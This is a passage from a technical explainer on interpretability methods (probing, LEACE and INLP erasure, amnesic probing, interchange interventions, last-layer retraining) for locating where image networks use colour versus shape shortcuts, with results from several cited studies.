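The layer is the same in all three rows, so probes read colour and shape perfectly in each. With *a* = 0, the network doesn't use colour, and colour overrides shape only in the last row. With a weight of 1 for colour and 2 for shape, colour never changes the answer but changes the network's confidence. If the usual logistic function turns scores into probabilities, the network gives "3" a probability of 0.95 when the 3 is red and 0.73 when it is green. An experiment that changes the colour should therefore compare probabilities as well as answers.

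### Images in which colour and shape disagree

Colour is easiest to change in the image. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained convolutional networks on ordinary photographs from six datasets. They then tested the networks on similar photographs in the original colours, in greyscale, and with the colour channels swapped, which turns red strawberries blue. Accuracy was highest with the original colours and lowest with the swapped channels. The drop depended more on the dataset than on the architecture, and it was smaller in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Some of the drop may reflect how unusual the recoloured images are.

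Making a network choose between colour and shape avoids some of this ambiguity. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents, which are networks that learn by trial and error to reach a goal in a maze. They trained the agents to reach a yellow line. In an earlier experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, agents trained on this goal generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek shrank the maze to 5 by 5 cells, removed the dead ends and used pure colours. This cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million runs through a maze.

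The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, which on its own would have suggested that nearly all the agents followed colour. When the line was green instead, others still preferred the gem, but many preferred the line, and that result alone would have suggested that many of the agents followed shape.

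Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this behaviour to the way images store colour. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line. The researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, which split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one. This choice explained just over half of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line (*R*² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which does not fit a simple preference for one channel.

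Which channel an agent relies on is arbitrary, and retraining with a different seed can change it. The same may be true of networks trained on coloured digits, so it is safer to test several training runs before drawing conclusions about an architecture.

These tests don't show at which layer colour affects the choice. If an agent ignores the red channel, its first filters may give red no weight, or they may pass red on to a later layer that discards it. The agent would behave the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing individual layers.

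### Erasing a property from one layer

One such change removes the direction that a probe has found. If *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited representation is

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

The rest of the network then runs on *h′*, and the researcher compares the new output with the original.

Removing one direction often leaves the property readable along others. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear classifier for the property, removes every direction the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what is left. It repeats this until a new classifier does hardly better than always giving the most common label.

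LEACE reaches the same goal in one step. For two colours, let δ be the difference between the average representation of red images and that of green ones, μ the average over all images, and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. The edited representation is

*h′* = *h* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction estimates how far an image lies towards red, and the edit moves the image back along δ by that amount. After the edit, red and green images have the same average, so no linear probe can get a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the layer.

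LEACE needs balanced images as much as a probe does. With balanced images in the two-number layer above, δ is (2, 0) and the edit turns (*c*, *s*) into (0, *s*), which leaves shape untouched. If 95% of the 3s are red and 95% of the 7s are green, δ is (2, 1.8) and the edit gives (0, *s* − 0.9*c*). In a network with output weights of 0 and 2, the edit lowers the score of a red 3 from 2 to 0.2. The network would then seem to rely on colour, although it uses only shape. INLP can go wrong in the same way.

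### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how erasing information from a model changes its behaviour. They used INLP to remove grammatical properties from the last layer of the language model BERT, just before it predicts a word. In the experiment below, the word to predict was also in the input, so the unedited model was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures are percentages.

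| Property | Accuracy of probe | Always the most common label | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect the phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. BERT's last layer therefore resembles the layer with *a* = 0, at least for the linearly readable part of this information. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure, though six is a small sample.

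The result applies to one layer. Erasing phrase boundaries from some of BERT's middle layers did lower its accuracy at predicting hidden words, so the model may use the boundaries in those layers and then keep them to the end without using them again. Similarly, erasing colour only from the last layer of an image network could miss an effect that colour had in earlier layers.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the erasure had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the final prediction step. For part of speech, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that the missing labels could account for the damage. But that is higher than the original accuracy, so the retraining itself may have helped.

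### Damage to other information

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that amnesic probing assumes an erasure method that removes only the target property. INLP often fails to do this. To erase the grammatical relations between words, which have 41 labels, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, so hardly any other information could remain.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with three methods. Mean projection finds one direction per label by subtracting the average representation of all other examples from the average for that label. The table gives their results for grammatical relations, with word accuracy in percent.

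| Method | Projections | Word accuracy after erasure | After as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

The random projections did even more damage than INLP, so the large drop after INLP is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Removing the property with mean projection or LEACE did clearly more damage than removing random directions. All three methods reduced probe accuracy for the property to nearly that of always guessing the most common label, so much of the damage from INLP was unnecessary.

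The two gentler methods still give different effect sizes. Mean projection lowered word accuracy by 14.6 percentage points and LEACE lowered it by 7.3, although both used 41 projections. A claim such as "colour accounts for 15 points of accuracy" would therefore reflect the erasure method as well as the network.

There are only ten colour labels, compared with 41 grammatical relations, so LEACE needs to remove at most nine directions to erase colour. In a layer with hundreds or thousands of numbers, this should do less damage to other information. The experiment still needs a control that removes random directions, and a direct check that a shape probe does equally well before and after the edit.

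### Properties that return in later layers

Later layers can make erased information detectable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The information had survived in a form that the linear classifiers could not detect, or at words that the edit did not cover.

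Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found an even fuller recovery in a transformer that processes images of galaxies. They used its representations to estimate redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. At the first of the transformer's twelve blocks, they applied LEACE to erase information about how widely a galaxy's light is spread. A linear probe's *R*² for this property fell from 0.903 to 0 at that block, but after the next block's attention step it was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the edit. Yet a property can return in full, as far as a probe can measure, without regaining all of its usefulness. At the end of the network, the erasure lowered the *R*² of a probe for redshift from 0.918 to 0.865, about five times the drop from an eraser fitted to shuffled labels.

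The same network shows that removing the most readable copy of a property can have almost no effect when other parts of the network also carry it. Attention in each block runs in twelve parallel units called heads. In the first block, one head gave the most accurate probe for the spread of light, with an *R*² of 0.767. Setting this head's output to zero changed the *R*² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002 in any group of galaxies, and a probe on the other eleven heads still reached 0.771. The network does use the spread of light, since the *R*² of its redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556 when the researchers replaced every galaxy with a compact blob of the same brightness.

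Another head in that block mattered most for the predictions, especially for dusty galaxies. Removing it lowered the *R*² for redshift by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next most important head. Probes could recover little about dust from this head, so choosing where to edit by probe accuracy would have missed it.

In image classifiers, information can also move to other positions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that had learned to rely partly on misleading backgrounds or on objects that often appear beside the target. They ran each network on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's original location with those from the image without the cue. The effect of each replacement is

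*W* = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

where all three are scores for the class that the network originally chose. A value of 1 means that the replacement removes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it changes nothing.

In 86% to 93% of cases, *W* fell below a fixed threshold and stayed there for several layers. The median depth at which this began was 57% of the way through the transformer for bird photographs and 62% for cars. In ResNet-50 it was 61% and 66%. Part of the fall in the transformer is inevitable if its classifier reads only the class token, because replacing image patches after the last block cannot then affect the answer. The cues were not colours, but the result suggests that changing a coloured digit's activations only where the ink was may have no effect in a late layer, even if colour has already decided the answer.

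Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer for each patch's distance from the camera and tracked a single direction through the network. Removing the probe's direction raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, while removing random directions had little effect beyond the first layer. Sanghavi acknowledges that this shows the direction matters to the probe, but doesn't show that it matters to the network's classification.

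Sanghavi also swapped the component along this direction between images and measured how far the distance probes at later layers followed the swap. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at the last layer. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes the distance. But the probes at later layers may also read different directions, which would make the effect appear to fade even if the edit remained in the transformer's running sum.

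### Swapping a property between images

Erasure has a drawback for colour, because ink always has some colour. *LIBERTy (2026)*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to properties that can be absent, such as a disease symptom. It regards erasure as ill-defined for properties that always have some value, such as a person's occupation. LEACE can be calculated for such properties, but the result is hard to interpret. In the two-number layer, erasing colour sets *c* to 0, a value that no red or green digit produces, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

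An interchange intervention avoids this by replacing one colour with another. The researcher runs the network on a base image and a source image, copies the colour part of the source's representation into the base's, and runs the remaining layers. If the base is a red 3 and the source is green, the edited two-number layer is (−1, 1), exactly the representation of a green 3. This edit is also more precise than the diagram study's, which replaced everything at a patch.

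In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) applied this method to colour and shape in vision transformers. They fine-tuned networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, to judge whether two objects were the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both properties matched. In a harder task, the networks judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, "same" or "different". CLIP and DINOv2 were right on at least 98% of test images in both tasks. A network needs both colour and shape to do this well, so the experiment mainly tests where it uses them and whether it stores them separately.

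To find the part of the representation that holds colour, the researchers used distributed alignment search. It learns a rotation *R*, which describes the representation along new axes, and a mask *m*, which has a 1 for each axis to copy and a 0 for each axis to keep. The edited representation is

*h′* = *R*ᵀ[(1 − *m*) ⊙ *Rh*(base) + *m* ⊙ *Rh*(source)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and *R*ᵀ rotates the result back. The network's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts *R* and *m* until the network gives the answer that it should give if only the object's colour had changed. A penalty encourages the mask to copy few axes. Lepori and colleagues repeated the search for shape and for every layer, and they tested each result on new images.

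The choice of image pairs prevents an edit from succeeding by copying the source image's answer instead of its colour. Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the correct answer is "different". The source image contains a brown object, and its correct answer is also "different". Copying brown into the orange cross should change the answer to "same", but copying the source's answer would leave it as "different". This safeguard is weaker in the harder task, where copying an answer could succeed about half the time.

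In CLIP, swaps of either property worked in the early layers, and each left the other property intact. From layer 5 onwards, counting from 0, swaps of both colour and shape did no better than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results. The separation was weaker in the other networks, including a masked autoencoder and a transformer trained on ImageNet classes. As a control, the researchers copied colour or shape from the wrong object in the source image, and these swaps succeeded no more often than chance.

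Taylor and Xu found that training on object recognition ties colour to form, so the clean separation in CLIP and DINOv2 may depend on the task as well as the network. Separation seems to help networks with new combinations of colour and shape. When Lepori and colleagues trained six networks on only 32 of the 256 combinations, those with more successful swaps were generally more accurate on the rest. A transformer trained from random weights reached 76.0% accuracy on unseen combinations, and adding a training objective that made it store colour and shape in separate parts of layer 3 raised this to 86.1%.

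### From single objects to comparisons

The swaps stop working at the layers where attention changes. In the main version of CLIP, each object covered four patches. In the first half of the network, an object's patches attended mostly to one another, and this attention peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6 in the simpler task and layer 5 in the harder one. Later, the objects' patches attended almost entirely to the background, where the network may store intermediate results.

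CLIP most likely extracts the colour and shape of each object in the early layers, compares the objects around layers 5 and 6, and then uses the result. Changing an object's colour at its own patches after that would be too late to affect the comparison, even though a colour probe on those patches might still identify the colour accurately.

Lepori and colleagues observed this pattern for the comparison itself. In the harder task, a linear probe could classify pairs as "same" or "different" almost perfectly from layer 5 onward. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the representation of a matching pair reliably changed CLIP's answer at layer 5, but the effect dropped sharply in deeper layers, even though the probe remained just as accurate there.

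The researchers also inserted new vectors into the parts of the representation that hold colour or shape. Sums of the vectors for two existing colours or shapes worked best, averages worked less well, and random vectors failed. The comparison therefore works for some vectors beyond those for the colours and shapes in the training images, but not for arbitrary ones.

### The risk of finding too much

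Distributed alignment search learns which directions to copy by searching for edits that change the answer. Lepori and colleagues note a criticism by Makelov and colleagues that the method can be too expressive, finding successful edits even when the network does not work in the proposed way.

A layer with two numbers shows how this could happen. The first number is +1 for red and −1 for green, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second number strongly affects the answer, but it is 0 for every ordinary image, so the network never uses colour. Suppose the search picks the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Copying the component along this direction from a green image, (−1, 0), into a red one, (1, 0), gives (0, −1). The second number is now −1, so the answer changes. The edit has changed the answer by activating a part of the network that is inactive for ordinary images, which could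 be mistaken for evidence that colour controls the answer.

In response, Lepori and colleagues cite a reply by Wu and colleagues disputing the criticism, and they follow the recommended practice of editing the running sum instead of the inside of a block. Their control with the wrong object also shows that the successful swaps depend on which object supplies the colour or shape. But a swap from an object of the wrong colour would also fail in the artificial layer, so this control does not rule out the problem. The failures after layer 5 are only mildly reassuring, because the objects' patches may have little influence on the answer by then.

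For coloured digits, a researcher could reduce this risk by finding the colour directions without using the network's answers, for example by applying LEACE to balanced images. Suppose a network has been trained on images in which 3s are usually red and 7s are usually green. The researcher copies the colour part of a green 5 into the representation of a red 3. If the answer stays "3", colour at that layer does not decide it. If it becomes "7", the network is using colour to choose the digit. If it becomes "5", the edit has also copied shape, and the colour directions need to be rechecked.

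## Retraining parts of the network to find where a shortcut arises

Erasing or swapping colour in a layer tests whether a trained network uses colour there, but doesn't show which layers cause the shortcut. The last hidden layer may represent the digit poorly, or it may represent the digit well but the final classifier gives colour too much weight. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can keep some layers fixed, retrain the others on images in which colour doesn't predict the digit, and measure how much the error rate falls.

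### A new last layer

The test that needs the least compute replaces only the final linear layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on biased images as usual, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small balanced set. The new layer is a linear probe for the class, and its output is the network's answer. The last point of a class profile measured on balanced images therefore estimates the accuracy this kind of retraining can reach.

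In the layer with one number for colour and one for shape, output weights of 2 for colour and 1 for shape made the network classify a green 3 as a 7. Colour doesn't help on balanced images, so a new output layer trained on them gives colour a weight near 0 and classifies the green 3 correctly, although the layer before it still contains the colour.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on coloured digits with five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on) and five colours. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and colour. In some cases it was 0%, so the network misclassified every image of at least one combination. Even then, a new last layer identified the digit's class with close to optimal accuracy.

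Last-layer retraining should fail if the last hidden layer doesn't encode the core feature. To look for such cases, the researchers joined pairs of pictures, one above the other. The upper picture was a 0 or a 1, and the lower one, which determined the label, was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on that digit alone and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still recovered the lower digit and the clothing well, but not the vehicle. When the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the images, retraining recovered all three almost as well as a network trained without the upper digit. In these experiments, last-layer retraining failed only when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much more complex than the spurious one.

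A new last layer can recover the core feature well even if the network didn't learn that feature from its training images. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone and then fitted new last layers to the lower halves. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothing and 61.4% for the vehicles. At perfect correlation, the networks trained on both halves clearly beat this control only for the digits, where they reached 99%. Their success with clothing may therefore have come from general features of edges and strokes. The same doubt applies to the coloured digits, because a probe can read grey digits accurately even from an untrained network.

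The table shows results for two sets of photographs. Waterbirds combines land birds and water birds with backgrounds that usually match. CelebA contains celebrity portraits labelled by whether the hair is blond, and only 1% show blond men. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Images | Worst group, original | Worst group, new last layer | Average, original | Average, new last layer |
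|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Average accuracy fell because the misleading cue helps on most images. Both networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet before training on the biased data, so much of their knowledge of birds may have come from that pretraining.

A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives. The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and refitted only its last layer on versions of the photographs repainted in other styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the class. On images whose shape and texture suggested different classes, this raised the rate at which the network classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the repainted photographs raised it to 81.4%. The last layer thus accounts for part of the network's preference for texture, but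 much of that preference comes from the features in earlier layers.

### Classifiers on intermediate layers

If late layers make the core feature harder to read, a classifier on an earlier layer might do better. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fitted linear classifiers at each depth of frozen networks and compared the best intermediate layer with the last one. They tested on coloured digits, photographs with misleading cues, images with added noise, and pictures in unfamiliar styles. They trained some classifiers on images from the changed distribution, such as balanced ones. They trained others on only the network's original biased training images and used the changed images only to choose the layer and settings.

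The table gives worst-group accuracy for convolutional networks. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several misleading cues.

| Images | Biased training, last layer | Biased training, best earlier layer | Balanced training, last layer | Balanced training, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

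With biased training images, the earlier layer was better by 8 to 26 percentage points, but with balanced images the difference was at most about 3 points. The last hidden layer of these networks therefore contained the core feature in a linearly readable form, though a classifier trained on biased images found it less easily there than in the earlier layer.

Memorisation may explain this difference. Suppose a network has memorised the few green 3s in its training set, and its last hidden layer places them among the red 3s. A new classifier trained on the same images can then rely on colour for the other images without making an error. New green 3s, which the network has not memorised, end up among the 7s.

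Uselis and Oh looked for a gap of this kind between training and test images. For images of one group, such as blond men, they computed

sensitivity = |1 − *D*(training, test) / *D*(training, training)|

where *D* is the average squared distance between two sets of images at one layer. A score of 0 means that test images lie as far from the training images as the training images lie from one another. For rare groups, the score was much higher at the last hidden layer than at intermediate ones. This fits the explanation from memorisation, although the score doesn't measure memorisation directly.

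On coloured digits, by contrast, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 points when the classifiers had plenty of changed images to train on, so the late layers had made the digit harder to read. This gain is slightly too high because the researchers chose the best layer by its test accuracy. In a vision transformer, the gain was only 1.1 points.

They also measured this layer by layer on the version with two classes, low digits and high digits. The class was easiest to read at layer 6 of a ResNet-18 and layer 7 of a vision transformer, both before the last layer, but on images with the same bias as the training set it was easiest to read at the last layer. This supports the expectation that the digit curve falls near the output of a network trained on biased digits, though they did not plot a colour curve beside it.

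Intermediate layers often have more numbers per image than the last layer, which could give classifiers trained on them an advantage. Uselis and Oh report similar findings after controlling for this, and with nonlinear probes.

### Training blocks on clean and skewed data

Both experiments start from a network fully trained on biased images. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, instead vary which layers learn from biased images. They call images with a misleading correlation "skewed" and images without it "clean", and they measure every network's error on clean test images.

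Let *E*(*c*) be the error of a network trained entirely on clean images, and *E*(*s*) that of a network trained entirely on skewed ones. The damage done by the shortcut is *E*(*s*) − *E*(*c*). For a chosen set of blocks *A*, let *E*(*c*, *A*) be the error when the blocks in *A* learn from skewed images and the rest come from the clean network. Let *E*(*s*, *A*) be the error when the blocks in *A* learn from clean images and the rest come from the skewed network. The damage then splits in two ways:

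*E*(*s*) − *E*(*c*) = [*E*(*s*) − *E*(*c*, *A*)] + [*E*(*c*, *A*) − *E*(*c*)]

*E*(*s*) − *E*(*c*) = [*E*(*s*) − *E*(*s*, *A*)] + [*E*(*s*, *A*) − *E*(*c*)]

In the first line, the first bracket measures spurious encoding by the blocks outside *A*. This is the extra error from training those blocks on skewed images instead of clean ones, with the blocks in *A* trained on skewed images in both cases. The second bracket measures the underuse of core features by the blocks in *A*. In the second line, the first bracket measures the amplification of spurious features by *A*, and the second measures the forgetting of core features by the other blocks.

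A made-up example with *A* as the final classifier shows how the parts differ.

| Earlier layers learn from | Final classifier learns from | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Clean images | 5% |
| Clean images | Skewed images | 15% |
| Skewed images | Clean images | 13% |
| Skewed images | Skewed images | 45% |

The damage is 40 points. By the first line, the earlier layers contribute 30 points through spurious encoding and the classifier 10. By the second, the earlier layers contribute 8 points through forgetting and the classifier 32 through amplification. The earlier layers' share of the shortcut therefore depends on whether one starts from the clean network or the skewed one.

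Tsoy and Konstantinov obtained the mixed networks by training two networks in parallel from the same initial weights. To measure *E*(*s*, *A*), for example, they trained the main network on a batch of skewed images and the second on the clean versions. After each step, they copied the main network's weights into the second network for every block outside *A*. The blocks in *A* can then adapt gradually to their neighbours, as in normal training, and all blocks receive the same amount of training. In contrast, a last layer fitted afterwards would be trained only on finished features.

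The experiments used the convolutional networks VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer DeiT-Ti. The researchers divided each into six blocks, of which the first was the initial convolutional layer and the sixth the final linear layer. They used three kinds of skew:

- In small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), a handwritten digit in the corner, like a watermark, indicated the class.
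- In Waterbirds, the background indicated the type of bird.
- In CelebA, gender indicated whether the hair was blond.

The clean sets contained the same kinds of cue, but the cues did not help predict the class. In a common skew, 127 of every 128 training images followed the misleading rule, and in a rare skew, 15 of every 16 did.

### Where encoding and forgetting occur

Tsoy and Konstantinov first looked at one block at a time and found that no single block accounted for the whole shortcut. For DeiT-Ti on the watermarked photographs, the six separate contributions to encoding added up to about 151% of the damage, and those to forgetting added up to about 3%.

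These odd totals make sense if the shortcut needs several blocks to work together. A clean block anywhere in the chain then removes much of the damage, so the same damage counts several times towards encoding. A single skewed block among clean ones does almost no damage, so forgetting is close to zero for every block. The pattern doesn't hold for DeiT-Ti on CelebA, where the contributions to encoding added up to only 15%, perhaps because the other blocks can pass on gender by another route.

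The researchers therefore moved a boundary through the network one block at a time and recorded how the totals grew as each block was added to those before the boundary. The table shows the results for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on common skews with the optimiser AdamW. Shares are percentages of the damage, and blocks are numbered 1 to 6.

| Images | Network | Block with the largest share of encoding | Its share | Last layer's share of forgetting |
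|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong watermark | DeiT-Ti | 2 | 40.3% | 80.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 4 | 45.6% | 76.1% |
| | VGG-11 | 4 | 72.3% | 75.7% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 4 | 67.6% | 80.7% |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-Ti | 3 | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 5 | 35.4% | 67.0% |
| | VGG-11 | 4 | 51.6% | 67.3% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 4 | 62.4% | 79.8% |
| CelebA | DeiT-Ti | 5 | 58.9% | 84.7% |
| | ResNet-18 | 5 | 64.5% | 80.2% |
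| | VGG-11 | 5 | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 5 | 59.4% | 87.9% |

Encoding of the watermark peaked in early or middle blocks, and encoding of gender peaked just before the final layer in all four networks. The peak also depends on the starting weights. The first block of DeiT-Ti contributed 1.1% of the encoding of the strong watermark after fine-tuning, but 23.7% when the network trained from random weights.

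The last column seems to say that the final linear layer forgets most of the core features. The formula gives it a plainer meaning. The share of forgetting for block *i* is

[*E*(*s*, blocks after *i*) − *E*(*s*, block *i* and those after it)] / [*E*(*s*) − *E*(*c*)]

No blocks come after block 6, so the first term for that block is simply *E*(*s*):

share for block 6 = [*E*(*s*) − *E*(*s*, {6})] / [*E*(*s*) − *E*(*c*)]

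This is the fraction of the damage that disappears when only the final layer learns from clean images. The numerator equals the amplification by block 6, as defined earlier. For DeiT-Ti on the watermarked photographs, the error was 3.4% after clean training and 17.5% after skewed training. Training the final layer on clean images removed 80.6% of that gap, or about 11.4 points, leaving an error of about 6.1%.

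The range of 66.9% to 87.9% is therefore consistent with the success of last-layer retraining. Most of the information the skewed network needed was still available in the last hidden layer. Only the remaining 12% to 33% of the damage reflects core features that the earlier blocks had lost or made unusable for a linear classifier.

The reverse experiment gave almost the opposite result. Training the final layer on skewed images on top of clean blocks caused at most 0.1% of the damage on the watermarked photographs. On test images where the watermark always matched the correct class, a fully skewed DeiT-Ti had an error of 0.3%. A network with clean blocks and a skewed final layer had an error of 3.4%, the same as a fully clean network, so the final layer had not used the watermark. The clean blocks may have weakened the watermark signal, as training weakened colour in the Trifeature networks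 that did not need it for their task. The core features may also have fitted the training images so well that the final layer had little to gain from another cue.

Retraining the final layer can thus remove most of a shortcut that the final layer could not have produced alone. Similarly, if a lamp has two switches in series, opening either one turns off the light, but both must be closed to turn it on.

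Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested whether these shares predict which layers to train differently. They changed the learning rate or weight decay of one or two blocks at a time, or froze all blocks but one. The shares helped predict how well changing the learning rate or freezing blocks worked, but not how well changing the weight decay worked. The best regression explained only 54% of the variation, and it included separate terms for the first and last layers.

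The paper gives two sets of figures for what determines where the shortcut arises. In the introduction, dataset and architecture explain 87.0% of the variance in encoding, and skew frequency and optimiser explain 62.3% of the variance in forgetting. In the results section, these figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. Both sets support the same ranking of factors.

None of the three skews sets colour against shape. The watermark is a small shape, the backgrounds differ in texture as well as colour, and in CelebA a colour is the target feature, so the peaks are a poor guide to coloured digits. Encoding is also measured relative to clean training, and ink colour is readable in the first layer however the network is trained. The encoding of ink colour might therefore peak at the depth where clean training would have begun to weaken colour, which need not be where a colour probe does best.

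### Whether readable nuisance information predicts failure

It would be convenient if a high curve for colour, or for any other property that should not matter, predicted poor performance on changed images. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *OOD-Probe*, tested a version of this idea on more than 20 training methods. Each dataset had several domains, which were sets of images that differed in some nuisance property:

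- the angle of rotated digits
- the strength and direction of the link between colour and label in coloured digits
- the source collection of photographs in VLCS
- the style of pictures in PACS, such as photo or sketch

The researchers trained a network on all domains but one and measured its accuracy on the held-out domain. They also fitted linear probes at several depths to predict which training domain an image came from. The table gives the correlation, across training methods, between probe accuracy and accuracy on the held-out domain. If readable nuisance information led to failure, the correlations should be negative.

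| Images | Probe 1 (earliest) | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Probe 4 | Probe 5 | Probe 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.03 | |
| Coloured digits | −0.19 | −0.05 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.26 | |
| VLCS | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| PACS | −0.59 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Most of the values are positive, and at the earliest probe the sign differs between VLCS and PACS. One possible reason for the high values is that some methods trained badly. On VLCS, a few methods scored only 44% to 53% while most scored above 70%, and any probe can extract less information from a network with poor features.

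Zhu and colleagues then compared results within each method, across the choice of missing domain. The correlations were now mostly negative for VLCS, from −0.44 to −0.88 for ordinary training, and mostly positive for the other three datasets. The same data can therefore yield correlations of opposite sign, depending on what one compares. Each of these correlations for VLCS, PACS and the coloured digits is calculated from only three or four domains.

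The result for coloured digits says little about colour, because the probe's target is the domain. Both colours are about equally common in every domain, so colour alone does not reveal where an image came from. The only clue is whether the colour fits the digit. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and colour disagrees with the label with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. The colour therefore fits the digit in

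0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

of images in the first domain, and by the same calculation in 65% and 30% of images in the other two. Even a perfect classifier could tell the first two domains apart with only 52.5% accuracy, and the first and third with 70%. Zhu and colleagues found probe accuracy only slightly above chance at every layer, which is compatible with colour that is perfectly readable throughout.

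The calculation also explains why the correlations within methods are so high for these digits, often above 0.95. Leaving out the third domain gives the network its hardest test, because colour there points to the wrong answer, and leaves the probe with the two domains that are hardest to tell apart. Both accuracies therefore fall together because of the dataset's design, whatever the network encodes.

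A network's responses can also reflect a nuisance property without any loss of accuracy. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained networks to name simple shapes whose position was correlated with the correct answer. When position matched the answer in about 60% of the training images, the last hidden layer gave somewhat similar responses to shapes in similar positions, but accuracy on images with random positions was higher than after training without the correlation.

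### What a depth profile suggests about where to retrain

The digit curve is more useful than the colour curve for deciding where to retrain. Suppose a five-layer network was trained on biased digits, and its own answers on balanced images have a chance-adjusted accuracy of 0.1. Linear probes trained and tested on balanced images give the following values.

| Layer | Colour, adjusted | Digit, adjusted |
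|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Training a new last layer should raise the network's accuracy from 0.1 to about 0.5, because that layer is the same classifier as the digit probe at layer 5. A classifier attached to layer 3 should reach about 0.8. Retraining layers 4 and 5 along with the final classifier might do better, since they can compute nonlinear functions of layer 3, but it would need a larger set of balanced images than fitting one linear layer. If the digit probes had low accuracy at every layer, no linear classifier on a single layer would be enough. The researcher would then have to retrain more of the network or use a method that changes training from the start, such as DeNetDM.

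The colour curve cannot show whether a new final classifier has worked. Replacing the classifier leaves all five layers unchanged, so every colour probe gives the same result as before.

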